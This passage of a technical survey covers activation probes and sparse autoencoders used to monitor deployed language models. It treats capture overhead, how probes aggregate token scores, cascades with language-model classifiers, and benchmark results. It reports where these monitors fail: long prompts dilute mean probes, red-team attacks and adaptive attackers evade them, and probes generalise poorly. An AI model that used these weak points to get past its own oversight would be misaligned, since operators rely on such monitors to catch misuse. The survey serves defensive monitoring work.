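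DMI-Lib slowed sharply when it exported more data than the link to the CPU could carry. In a test of prefill alone, which produces activations fastest, a small set of hooks added an overhead of 13% to 32%. All 325 hooks together added 575% to 726%, enough to make a ten-second job take more than a minute. Larger buffers only delayed the slowdown. PyTorch hooks had an overhead of 807%.

The number of hooks was probably not the main cause of the overhead, since 280 hooks added less than 7% in the offline tests. The full set included complete tables of attention scores, whose size grows with the square of prompt length. Recording fewer requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test.

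### Running the monitor on the GPU

Most monitors need only a score, so the benchmarks of ORIGAMI, which computes scores on the GPU, are more relevant to them. Blum and colleagues tested nine applications, one at a time, on 80 GB Nvidia A100 GPUs. Eight ran on four models, from Llama-3.1-8B to the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large, and the ninth ran on a single model. They submitted 250 prompts as fast as the server accepted them, with 512-token inputs and 128-token answers. The baseline was vLLM with its normal optimisations on.

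The average loss of throughput was 1.84%. This may well be too high an estimate for an ordinary probe, because seven of the nine applications change the model's activations instead of only reading them, and several do so in many layers. A hallucination probe that reads a single layer was among the applications that reduced throughput least. The loss was larger when applications ran together. With six active at once on Llama-3.1-8B, throughput was 9.7% below that of unmodified vLLM, and it returned to normal once the operator had switched them all off.

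Zhang and colleagues report similar results. With their probes, transcoder or SAE running, vLLM kept at least 96% of its normal throughput on models with 4 billion parameters. It kept between 17% and 85% when the monitor was connected in the ways other designs require.

Monitors that need attention scores add more overhead. Blum and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. FlashInspect, which keeps only the largest scores, reduced throughput by 5.2%, while recalculating the scores after the normal attention operation reduced it by 19.9%.

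Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had the largest effect. An SAE on one layer increased the average time per token by 2.6% to 9.1%, depending on the model. SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8% and reduced throughput by up to 29.9%. The operator would need about 43% more GPUs to make up for the 29.9% loss, compared with 1.9% more for the average loss over the nine applications.

The single-layer result is of the same order as the calculated 3.4%, although the dictionaries may have differed in size. Going from one layer to five multiplied the overhead by roughly five, so an operator who wants SAE features from many layers can't expect the overhead per layer to fall much.

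Blum and colleagues also measured how much of the overhead comes from memory. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on four A100s with five SAEs, which occupied 11.5 GB on each GPU. The model's own weights take up about 35 GB per GPU at two bytes per parameter, so the SAEs used about a quarter of the remaining space. When they switched off the SAEs' operations but left the weights in place, the server completed 12% more requests. When they also gave the memory back to the KV cache, completions rose by a further 20%. The cache grew by half, and the server could handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

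In this test, the memory the SAEs occupied reduced performance more than their calculations did. Blum and colleagues chose inputs and outputs of 6,000 tokens each to increase demand on the cache, so the effect would be smaller for short conversations. The server recovers this capacity only while the SAEs are off, which helps an operator who turns them on for an investigation but not one who needs SAE features for every request.

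### Why the rankings disagree

The measured overhead of vLLM-Hook varies widely between benchmarks. When IBM used it to detect prompt injections on an 8-billion-parameter Granite model, the running time rose from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, or about 1%. But Yu and colleagues found that vLLM-Hook made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token.

Both results may well be correct, because IBM's detector reads attention data from selected heads and needs the query of only the last token, while Yu and colleagues exported the activations of every layer while requests were arriving continuously. IBM's figure comes from a short demonstration, so it is little evidence about a busy server. The test by Yu and colleagues is equally weak evidence about a monitor that needs one small vector per request. It also predates the current version of vLLM-Hook. Ko and colleagues describe that version's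 effect on decoding as small but give no measurement.

The two projects have also compared their tools with vLLM's own extraction feature, and each found its own tool better. *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, a post by ProjectDMX, the project behind DMI-Lib, reports a test of Qwen3-4B on one A100. The test covered only prefill and excluded storage overhead. With 32 requests in a batch, DMI-Lib reduced throughput by 2.7% and vLLM's feature by 41.7%. With a single request, the losses were 14.0% and 20.4%. DMI-Lib also captured about 13 times as much data per token, because it recorded values at roughly 438 points in the model (ProjectDMX, *Beyond Hidden States*), while vLLM's feature recorded them at 37.

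These figures are hard to reconcile with the speed of the hardware. The 37 activations take up about 189 kB per token, so 13 times as much data would be about 2.5 MB. At the reported 23,995 tokens per second, DMI-Lib would have had to export 59 GB per second, but an A100's link to the CPU can carry only about 32 GB per second in one direction. A live service couldn't sustain that rate, so the test probably measured either a burst that fitted in the GPU's buffer or a run in which some of the data never reached the CPU.

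IBM reports much lower delays for vLLM-Hook than for vLLM's feature, but only when vLLM-Hook captures just the last token. When both tools capture every token, IBM reports an advantage in memory instead. IBM's speed claim therefore depends largely on exporting less data, while ProjectDMX's claim depends on exporting more data with little extra overhead. IBM's speed comparison would be more useful to an operator with a last-token probe, and ProjectDMX's comparison to a researcher who wants a full record of the model's internal values.

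Measured overhead depends just as much on the baseline. Yu and colleagues reported that NNsight's average overhead was 62.3% relative to Hugging Face. Blum and colleagues found that NNsight and TransformerLens reduced throughput by between 85% and 99.8% relative to vLLM, even when only steering the model or running a probe. Most of that gap comes from losing vLLM's fast engine rather than from the monitor itself.

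Speed also depends on the software's version. In its developers' tests, the vLLM-Lens plug-in was 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version 0.6.3 on one GPU. With a forthcoming version of NNsight, the difference disappeared on one GPU and shrank to a factor of 1.9 on four.

Each of these benchmarks comes from the developers of one of the systems it tested, and no benchmark tested all the systems on the same workload. The developers know how to configure their own tool and choose workloads it was designed for. The large differences, such as those between eager execution and graph replay, have a clear technical explanation and appear in several groups' results. A difference of a few percentage points between DMI-Lib and ORIGAMI means very little, because they ran on different GPUs and engines, and one exported activations while the other mostly kept its results on the GPU.

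### Models with hundreds of billions of parameters

Most of these tests used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The evidence on larger models mainly shows that capture is possible and includes less information about its overhead.

vLLM-Lens first reports the plug-in's speed on OPT-30B, an older open model from Meta. Generating 1,000 answers and saving one layer's activations for every token took about 20% longer than generating the answers with vLLM alone, but the plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The paper then applies three lie-detection probes to 371 test conversations on a series of larger models, using machines with four H100s each.

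| Model | Parameters | Machines | Time for 371 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 1 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 1 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 5 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4 min 26 s |

Capture therefore works on a trillion-parameter model spread over 16 GPUs, and it is fast enough for research. But the developers didn't publish times for the same conversations without the probes, so the table doesn't show how much the probes slowed these models. The test was also a batch job, in which nobody was waiting for an individual answer.

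Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, to train a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines could finish the job in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken almost a week.

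This kind of harvesting is much easier than live monitoring. Goodfire had all its text in advance, including the answers, so it could process everything as prefill and skip decode. It chose not to support CUDA graphs because it considered them useful mainly in decode. It could also spread the work over as many machines as it liked, and a delay of several seconds in writing a file would not have mattered. The priority was to save every vector with a record of its source document and position.

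A live monitor has to work during decode and deliver its result in time, but it usually handles far less data. Goodfire saved about 11 kB per token, which at 14,000 tokens per second would produce about 154 MB per second on each machine. A probe that runs on the GPU and returns a four-byte score for every token would send only 56 kB per second. The operator of a trillion-parameter model could therefore monitor it without a storage system like Goodfire's, but would have to keep the graphs that Goodfire didn't need.

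Goodfire's harvest used about 480 GPU-hours, and the company needs to repeat it only when it wants more data or studies another model. A monitor that reduces throughput by 2% on a service with 1,000 GPUs would use that much compute every day.

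## Probes trained on labelled examples

A probe adds very little computation, so its value depends almost entirely on how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. That depends on its training examples and on how it combines thousands of token scores into one result. Researchers have used linear probes since 2016, at first to study what information a network's layers contain. By 2024, *Activation Monitoring* had reported that simple probes could compete with text classifiers as safety monitors. Later studies compare probes with stronger classifiers, on data that differs more from the probes' training examples.

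### Training a linear probe

Let $w$ be the vector of a linear probe's weights and $b$ a constant that the probe adds to the weighted sum. Suppose request $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, with activations $x_{i,1}, \dots, x_{i,n_i}$ at the chosen layer. The simplest probe averages the weighted sums over all tokens and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

$f(X_i) = \dfrac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} w^\top x_{i,j} + b, \qquad p_i = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-f(X_i)}}$

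The developer gives each training request a label $\ell_i$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$L = -\sum_i \left[\ell_i \log p_i + (1-\ell_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$

For a harmful request, the loss is 0.11 if the probe outputs 0.9 and 2.3 if it outputs 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. Training a probe doesn't change the language model's weights, so the developer can compute the activations once, store them and train many probes on them. The training set can also be small. Kramár and colleagues used about 3,200 requests for their Gemini probes.

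An operator shouldn't treat the output $p_i$ as a probability, even though it looks like one. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes' scores were mostly too low, by amounts that varied between datasets. If a probe is trained on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, its scores also don't reflect how rare harm is in live traffic. The operator has to choose the threshold using separate data.

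### From token scores to one verdict

Let $z_j = w^\top x_j + b$ be the score of token $j$. A mean probe averages these scores over the prompt. An exponential moving average (EMA) gives more weight to recent tokens. The monitor updates it at every token and keeps the highest value:

$m_j = \alpha z_j + (1-\alpha)\,m_{j-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0, \qquad f_{\mathrm{EMA}} = \max_j m_j$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Kramár and colleagues used, the newest token counts for half of the average.

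An attention probe has a second trained vector, $q$, which determines how much each token counts:

$f_{\mathrm{attn}} = \dfrac{\sum_j e^{s_j} z_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_j = q^\top x_j$

The result is still an average over the whole prompt, but a token with $s_j = 3$ counts about 20 times as much as one with $s_j = 0$.

Kramár and colleagues introduced MultiMax, which doesn't average at all. It has several heads, each with its own weight vector. For each head $h$ it takes the highest token score, and it adds up the results:

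$f_{\mathrm{MultiMax}} = \sum_h \max_j z_j^{(h)}$

The maximum of rolling means, which McKenzie and colleagues introduced, is a compromise. The probe averages the scores in every window of $T$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

$f_{\mathrm{roll}} = \max_t \dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{j=t-T+1}^{t} z_j$

McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues used windows of 10 and replaced the plain average in each window with an attention-weighted one.

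The attention, MultiMax and rolling probes in the Gemini study also pass each activation through a small neural network, with two layers of 100 units, before scoring it. For activations of 4,096 numbers and ten attention heads, such a probe would have about 420,000 weights, 100 times as many as a linear probe. Running it would still take only about 1/19,000 of the computation needed to run a model with 8 billion parameters.

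A simple example shows why the choice matters. Suppose that ordinary tokens score −2, that tokens in a harmful passage score +4, and that the monitor raises an alarm above 0. The harmful passage is 20 tokens long. If the prompt contains only 20 other tokens, the mean is +1 and the monitor raises an alarm. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the mean is

$\dfrac{20 \times 4 + 9{,}980 \times (-2)}{10{,}000} = -1.988$

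A completely harmless prompt would score −2. An operator could lower the threshold to −1.99, but the averages of real prompts vary by far more than 0.01, so this would also flag many harmless ones.

Using the maximum token score avoids the dilution, because harmless tokens can't lower it. But a single harmless token that scores above 0 then causes a false alarm, and this is more likely in longer prompts. If each harmless token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 0, the monitor flags 1% of harmless prompts with 100 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000.

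The table gives the verdicts for the example with one weight vector and windows of 10 tokens, assuming that $s_j$ is 3 for tokens in the harmful passage and 0 for all others.

| Method | Harmful passage, 40-token prompt | Harmful passage, 10,000-token prompt | Harmless 10,000-token prompt with one stray score of +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.0 | −1.99 | −2.0 |
| Attention | +3.7 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
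| EMA | +4.0 | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Maximum | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | +4.0 | +4.0 | −1.4 |

Attention helps a lot in the short prompt, where the harmful passage gets 95% of the weight, but in the long prompt the passage gets only 4%. It would raise an alarm there only if its $s_j$ were at least 5.5 above the rest, and in a prompt of 900,000 tokens about 10 above. Training on short prompts alone is unlikely to produce such a large gap, since a much smaller one already gives the right answer.

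The rolling mean is correct in all three cases, but only because the passage is longer than the window. If just three tokens scored +4, their window would average −0.2 and the monitor would miss them. Attention weights within the window help with short passages, but they bring back some of the risk of false alarms. If the stray token in the last column had $s_j = 3$, it would get 69% of its window's weight and the window would score +2.1.

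### Updating the score token by token

An attention probe's verdict depends on every token, so a monitor might seem to need all the earlier activations each time the model generates a new one. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only two numbers per head. Since $q$ is fixed, $s_j$ and $z_j$ don't change after the monitor has computed them. It can keep the current verdict $A_n$ and the total $Z_n = \sum_{j \le n} e^{s_j}$, and update both when the next token arrives:

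$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{s_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \dfrac{e^{s_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\,(z_{n+1} - A_n)$

After 100 ordinary tokens from the example, $Z$ is 100 and $A$ is −2. If the next token has $s = 3$ and $z = 4$, $Z$ rises to 120.1. The new token gets 16.7% of the weight, which raises $A$ to −1.0. The monitor can then discard the token's activation. With ten heads, it stores 20 numbers per request, however long the conversation is. In practice, it stores the logarithm of $Z$, because the exponentials can exceed the range of the number format.

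The other methods need just as little memory. A mean probe needs a running total and a count, and a rolling mean needs the last few scores and the highest average so far. This approach also suits inference engines that split a long prompt over several steps, because the monitor can process each piece as it arrives. In principle, an operator could save the running sums with a cached system prompt, so that the monitor would still count the tokens the engine skips.

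### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. A request for medical or investment advice can be high-stakes without being misuse, so when a probe flags an interaction, the natural response is to examine it more closely rather than refuse the request.

For training data, the researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then messages that people in those situations might send. The roughly 8,000 messages vary in length, tone and style and are in English, French, German and Hindi. GPT-4o also rated each message, and the researchers removed those with a middling or uncertain rating. They also removed messages that contained the most revealing words, because a classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training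 data.

The six test sets came from different sources than the training data. Five contain text written by people, including medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues and social media posts about mental health, and the sixth contains synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools. An attention probe on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 on these sets. The probes scored above 0.99 on new synthetic messages like those in training, so they did clearly worse on data from other sources. Probes on smaller models did almost as well, with 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B.

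Attention probes, mean probes and softmax probes (which weight each token by its own score) did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Probes on the last token did consistently badly, even though that token takes by far the fewest resources to capture.

The probes performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task. The largest prompted models did better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper reports an AUROC of 0.929 for the prompted Llama-3.3-70B in one appendix and 0.970 in another. On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than nearly all the language models and flagged short remarks such as "What's the schedule?".

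All these tests are easier than live traffic because half of the cases are high-stakes and GPT-4o had already removed the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may have partly learned GPT-4o's own criteria for high stakes. Its labels do seem reasonable, since they matched human annotators' labels 87% of the time, while the annotators matched each other only 78% of the time.

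Gao used the same benchmark to test a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64% of high-stakes cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, and 74% at one set for 10%.

McKenzie and colleagues claim a saving of six orders of magnitude by comparing the attention probe's 16,384 operations per token with 16 billion for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is fair to the two classifiers, but the operator's bill will shrink by a far smaller factor. The service already runs a model with 70 billion parameters, so adding one with 8 billion increases the computation by about 11%. If capturing activations for the probe slows the service by 1% or 2%, as in the better measurements of ORIGAMI, using the probe instead of the 8-billion-parameter model saves the operator roughly nine-tenths of the cost of monitoring.

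Extra training on a few examples from the intended setting improved the probes considerably. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the language models the same extra training, so this comparison doesn't show that probes would do better with equal data.

### Requests for help with cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues studied how to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This problem is narrower, but it is also harder because many legitimate security questions look almost the same as harmful ones.

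The training data was mostly short requests (attacks, harmless security questions and ordinary traffic), with some multi-turn conversations. The researchers set the thresholds using short attacks and short ordinary requests. The test set also included long prompts, known jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and new attacks from automated red-teaming, in which another model searches for requests that get past the monitor. The training, threshold and test sets shared no prompts, and ordinary traffic for training and testing came from different Google products. The long ordinary prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly source code.

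To compare monitors by a single number, the study weights missed attacks by 5, false alarms on harmless security questions by 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic by 50. The published totals match this formula, where a bar means the average over the test sets of that kind:

$E = \dfrac{5\,\overline{\mathrm{FNR}} + 2\,\overline{\mathrm{FPR}}_{\mathrm{security}} + 50\,\overline{\mathrm{FPR}}_{\mathrm{ordinary}}}{57}$

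The researchers trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. The table shows some of the results.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
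| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
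| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 14.15% | 8.63% |

The results on long prompts follow the pattern of the numerical example. The mean probe missed 99.13% of long attacks and the plain attention probe missed 87.88%, though neither flagged many long ordinary prompts. MultiMax and the EMA caught nearly all the attacks but flagged far too many ordinary prompts. The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, missed 3.03% of the attacks and flagged 1.23% of the ordinary prompts. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which this probe would have missed seven. With so few cases, its true miss rate could easily be between 1.5% and 6%.

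Missed long attacks count for little in the weighted error. Missing every one would add only 1.75 points to a probe's total, the same as flagging an extra 2% of ordinary traffic. This is why the plain attention probe got a better total than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite despite missing most long attacks. A heavy penalty for false alarms makes sense when attacks are rare, but an operator worried about long prompts should check the long-attack column separately.

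In the paper's table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had lower weighted errors than one version of the rolling attention probe, which had an error of 2.50%. The selected probe's error of 2.64% was also higher than Flash's 2.04%. The paper's text nevertheless says that the first version outperformed all the language models. This sentence may be left over from an earlier draft, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With those weights, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash, but its threshold was so strict that it missed 10% of long attacks and 70% of red-team attacks.

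Which classifier is better therefore depends on how the operator weighs the two kinds of error. The probes also had an advantage because the researchers could adjust their thresholds to suit the weights given to each error, while each prompted model gave a fixed yes or no. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a good probe comes close to a prompted Gemini model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

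Training on long prompts also solved the long-context problem, but it cost 22 times as much. If each token's activation is 4,096 two-byte numbers, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt would take up 7.4 GB. The training data then doesn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the developer has to keep loading it in pieces. The rolling attention probe got most of the benefit without any long training examples.

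The three best probes were statistically indistinguishable from each other and clearly better than the linear probes. They were the selected probe, its variant with a different final step, and a design found by AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs. The plain attention probe is a good choice where prompts don't get much longer than those in training. On public datasets without such an increase in length, its typical AUROC was about 0.98, at least as high as that of the newer designs.

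None of the classifiers was reliable against people trying to evade it. The selected probe missed 2.41% of the known jailbreaks but 42.46% of the red-team attacks, while the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.74% and 20.65%, respectively. The EMA probe missed the fewest red-team attacks of any monitor in the table (14.15%), but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

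### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Even the selected probe's false positive rate of 0.7% on short ordinary requests would mean about 7,000 false alarms per million. An operator can reduce this number with a cascade, in which a language model decides the cases that the probe finds hard. Kramár and colleagues define one with two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, on the probe's score $f(x)$:

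$\text{verdict}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f(x) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$

If the doubtful requests are about as long as the others, the expected cost per request is

$\mathbb{E}[C] = c_{\mathrm{probe}} + \Pr(\tau_1 < f(x) < \tau_2)\; c_{\mathrm{LM}}$

The probe uses almost no compute, so a cascade that defers 8% of requests to the language model uses about 8% as much compute as running the language model on every request.

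In the Gemini study, a cascade in which the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. (An appendix gives the share for this cascade as about 3%.) Deferring a random 8% would have given an expected error of 2.59%, barely below the probe's 2.64%. So the improvement must come from deferring cases where the probe is likely to be wrong and Flash is likely to be right.

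The error bars are wide, however, and overlap for most of the cascades in the study. The bars for probes reflect how much the result would change with another 100 random starts, and those for Flash the limited number of test cases. The researchers also drew their cost curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look slightly better than it would on new data. The study gives good evidence that a cascade can match Flash at a small fraction of the cost, but only weak evidence that it does better.

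McKenzie and colleagues found a smaller saving. Their cascade had to defer 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to perform as well as that model alone. They deferred the cases closest to the median probe score and averaged the two classifiers' scores. This works when half the cases are high-stakes, because the median then lies between the high-stakes and low-stakes cases. In live traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, the median request is harmless, so the rule would defer ordinary requests rather than borderline ones. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this rule for deployment.

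A live service would more likely defer everything above $\tau_1$ to the language model, which would make all decisions to block. Anthropic also uses a cascade in production, though its first stage differs from the Gemini probes. In any cascade, the lower threshold limits what the whole system can catch. If 10% of harmful requests score below $\tau_1$, they never reach a later classifier.

### Unfamiliar data and unlabelled harms

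All of these tests measure how well a probe detects labelled harms under changes that the researchers chose. Kramár and colleagues tested longer prompts and new jailbreaks, but every attack was still a cyberattack. A high score doesn't show whether the probe would detect requests for help with fraud, for example, because it was given no examples of fraud. McKenzie and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since developers have to decide in advance which concepts to monitor, and any they overlook go unmonitored.

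A probe can perform poorly on a new dataset even when the harm is familiar, because it may have learned the vocabulary or style of its training examples instead of the harm itself. One of McKenzie and colleagues' probes flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of only 0.78 for standard probes trained on one of two collections of harmful text and tested on the other, even though the model was the same.

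A fair test leaves whole datasets out of training, not just individual examples. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) did this with 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless chat. It cites earlier work in which leaving out datasets lowered the AUROC of similar classifiers by 8 to 16 points on a scale of 100.

They also tested a remedy in which the monitor adds a 29-token instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input. The probe reads the activation at the end of that instruction. The engine then discards the extra tokens, so the model's answer to the user doesn't change. This takes little extra compute because the instruction is short and the KV cache already contains the rest of the conversation. It may make last-token probes more useful, because the instruction prompts the model to gather the relevant information where the probe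 reads it.

An instruction to label the input as malicious or benign raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose probe was already near the maximum. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well, so the request to classify seems to matter more than how the classes are defined, although the real labels did help at a false positive rate of 1%. Similar instructions also improved attention, MultiMax and mean probes in most cases. The gains were modest, and smaller than the losses in the earlier work.

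*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to the activations of one version of a model, so an operator should retest it after fine-tuning or compressing the model.

When an operator discovers a new kind of misuse, it may have only a few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this situation on spam emails and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones raised AUROC by about 0.05 compared with training on equal numbers of each. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared. They also had a language model write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. Increasing them tenfold or more made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn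 the language model's style.

Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that more complex misbehaviour may need more examples. Their method could still give an operator a first probe soon after an incident, since harmless traffic is plentiful. But it needs at least one confirmed case, so it can't detect a harm nobody has noticed yet.

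## Sparse autoencoder features as monitoring signals

An ordinary probe can flag a request without showing the operator why. Its 4,096 weights have no individual meaning, so a probe that reacts to the word "emergency" looks much like one that detects danger. With the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an operator could show a reviewer which concepts caused an alarm. But the features would also have to detect harm about as well as an ordinary probe, and in most published comparisons they did somewhat worse.

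### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one of the intermediate values inside a feed-forward block. Many neurons are active in several unrelated contexts, so a monitor can't assume that one neuron will indicate malware and nothing else. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives superposition as the likely reason. A language model represents more concepts than it has separate directions for, so the directions have to overlap.

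The numbers in a residual-stream vector have the same problem. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and the model needs to represent three concepts:

$d_{\text{cooking}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_{\text{chemistry}} = (-0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad d_{\text{law}} = (-0.6,\ -0.8)$

The first number is −0.6 for both chemistry and law, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The second number differs between those two, but it is 0 both for cooking and when no concept is present. Neither number stands for one concept. The arrangement still works as long as the model rarely uses several concepts at once.

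An SAE tries to recover the three directions from a large collection of activations, without any labels. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature values, $f(x)$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these values to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

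The first SAEs for language models used a ReLU for $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty in the training loss:

$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$

The sparse autoencoder's training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of all feature values. Every active feature increases the second term, so training keeps a feature active only where it reduces the error by more than that increase.

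A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty because it keeps the $K$ highest feature values for each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero. Its sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, regardless of their values.

### A worked example

Suppose the SAE has learned the three directions exactly, uses them for both encoding and decoding, and has no biases. The model computes the activation $x = (-1.7,\ 2.6)$.

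| Feature | Weighted sum | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | −1.7 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Law | −1.06 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $3.1 \times (-0.6,\ 0.8) = (-1.86,\ 2.48)$. It differs from the activation by $(0.16,\ 0.12)$, so the squared error is 0.04, or 0.4% of the activation's squared length of 9.65.

The L1 penalty distorts this result by pushing feature values too low during training. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is 1.28 at the chemistry feature's correct value of 3.1, but 1.24 at 2.9. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduces a kind of SAE designed to avoid such side effects. A TopK SAE with $K = 1$ would keep the full 3.1, but it would lose a concept whenever a token involved two.

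Even a very small reconstruction error can affect a monitor. A linear probe with weights $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ would score the original activation 0.2 and the reconstruction 0. If the small component missing from the reconstruction distinguished dangerous chemistry questions from homework, the SAE would have discarded the information required to tell them apart.

A 2025 report from Google DeepMind by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found signs of such a loss in practice. They trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, some on the original activations and some on SAE reconstructions. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, using the reconstructions lowered AUROC by only 0.002. On datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, it lowered AUROC by 0.048, or by 0.039 after the researchers trained the SAE further on chat data.

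A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features match the model's own concepts. Nobody has a list of those concepts to compare with, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial data from known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating an SAE's dictionary as complete.

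### How features get their labels

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names, so a language model usually labels them. Smith and colleagues gave the model passages where a feature had its highest values, passages where it had lower values, and passages where it was inactive, and had the model describe the kind of text that activates the feature.

In a second step, the language model tests the label by using it to predict how active the feature will be in each new passage. The label's score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual values. Smith and colleagues warn that an average over all features can look better than it should, because a feature active on one token in a million counts as much as one active on every tenth token. They recommend weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

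Labels can still be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an operator searching the labels for Italy wouldn't have found it.

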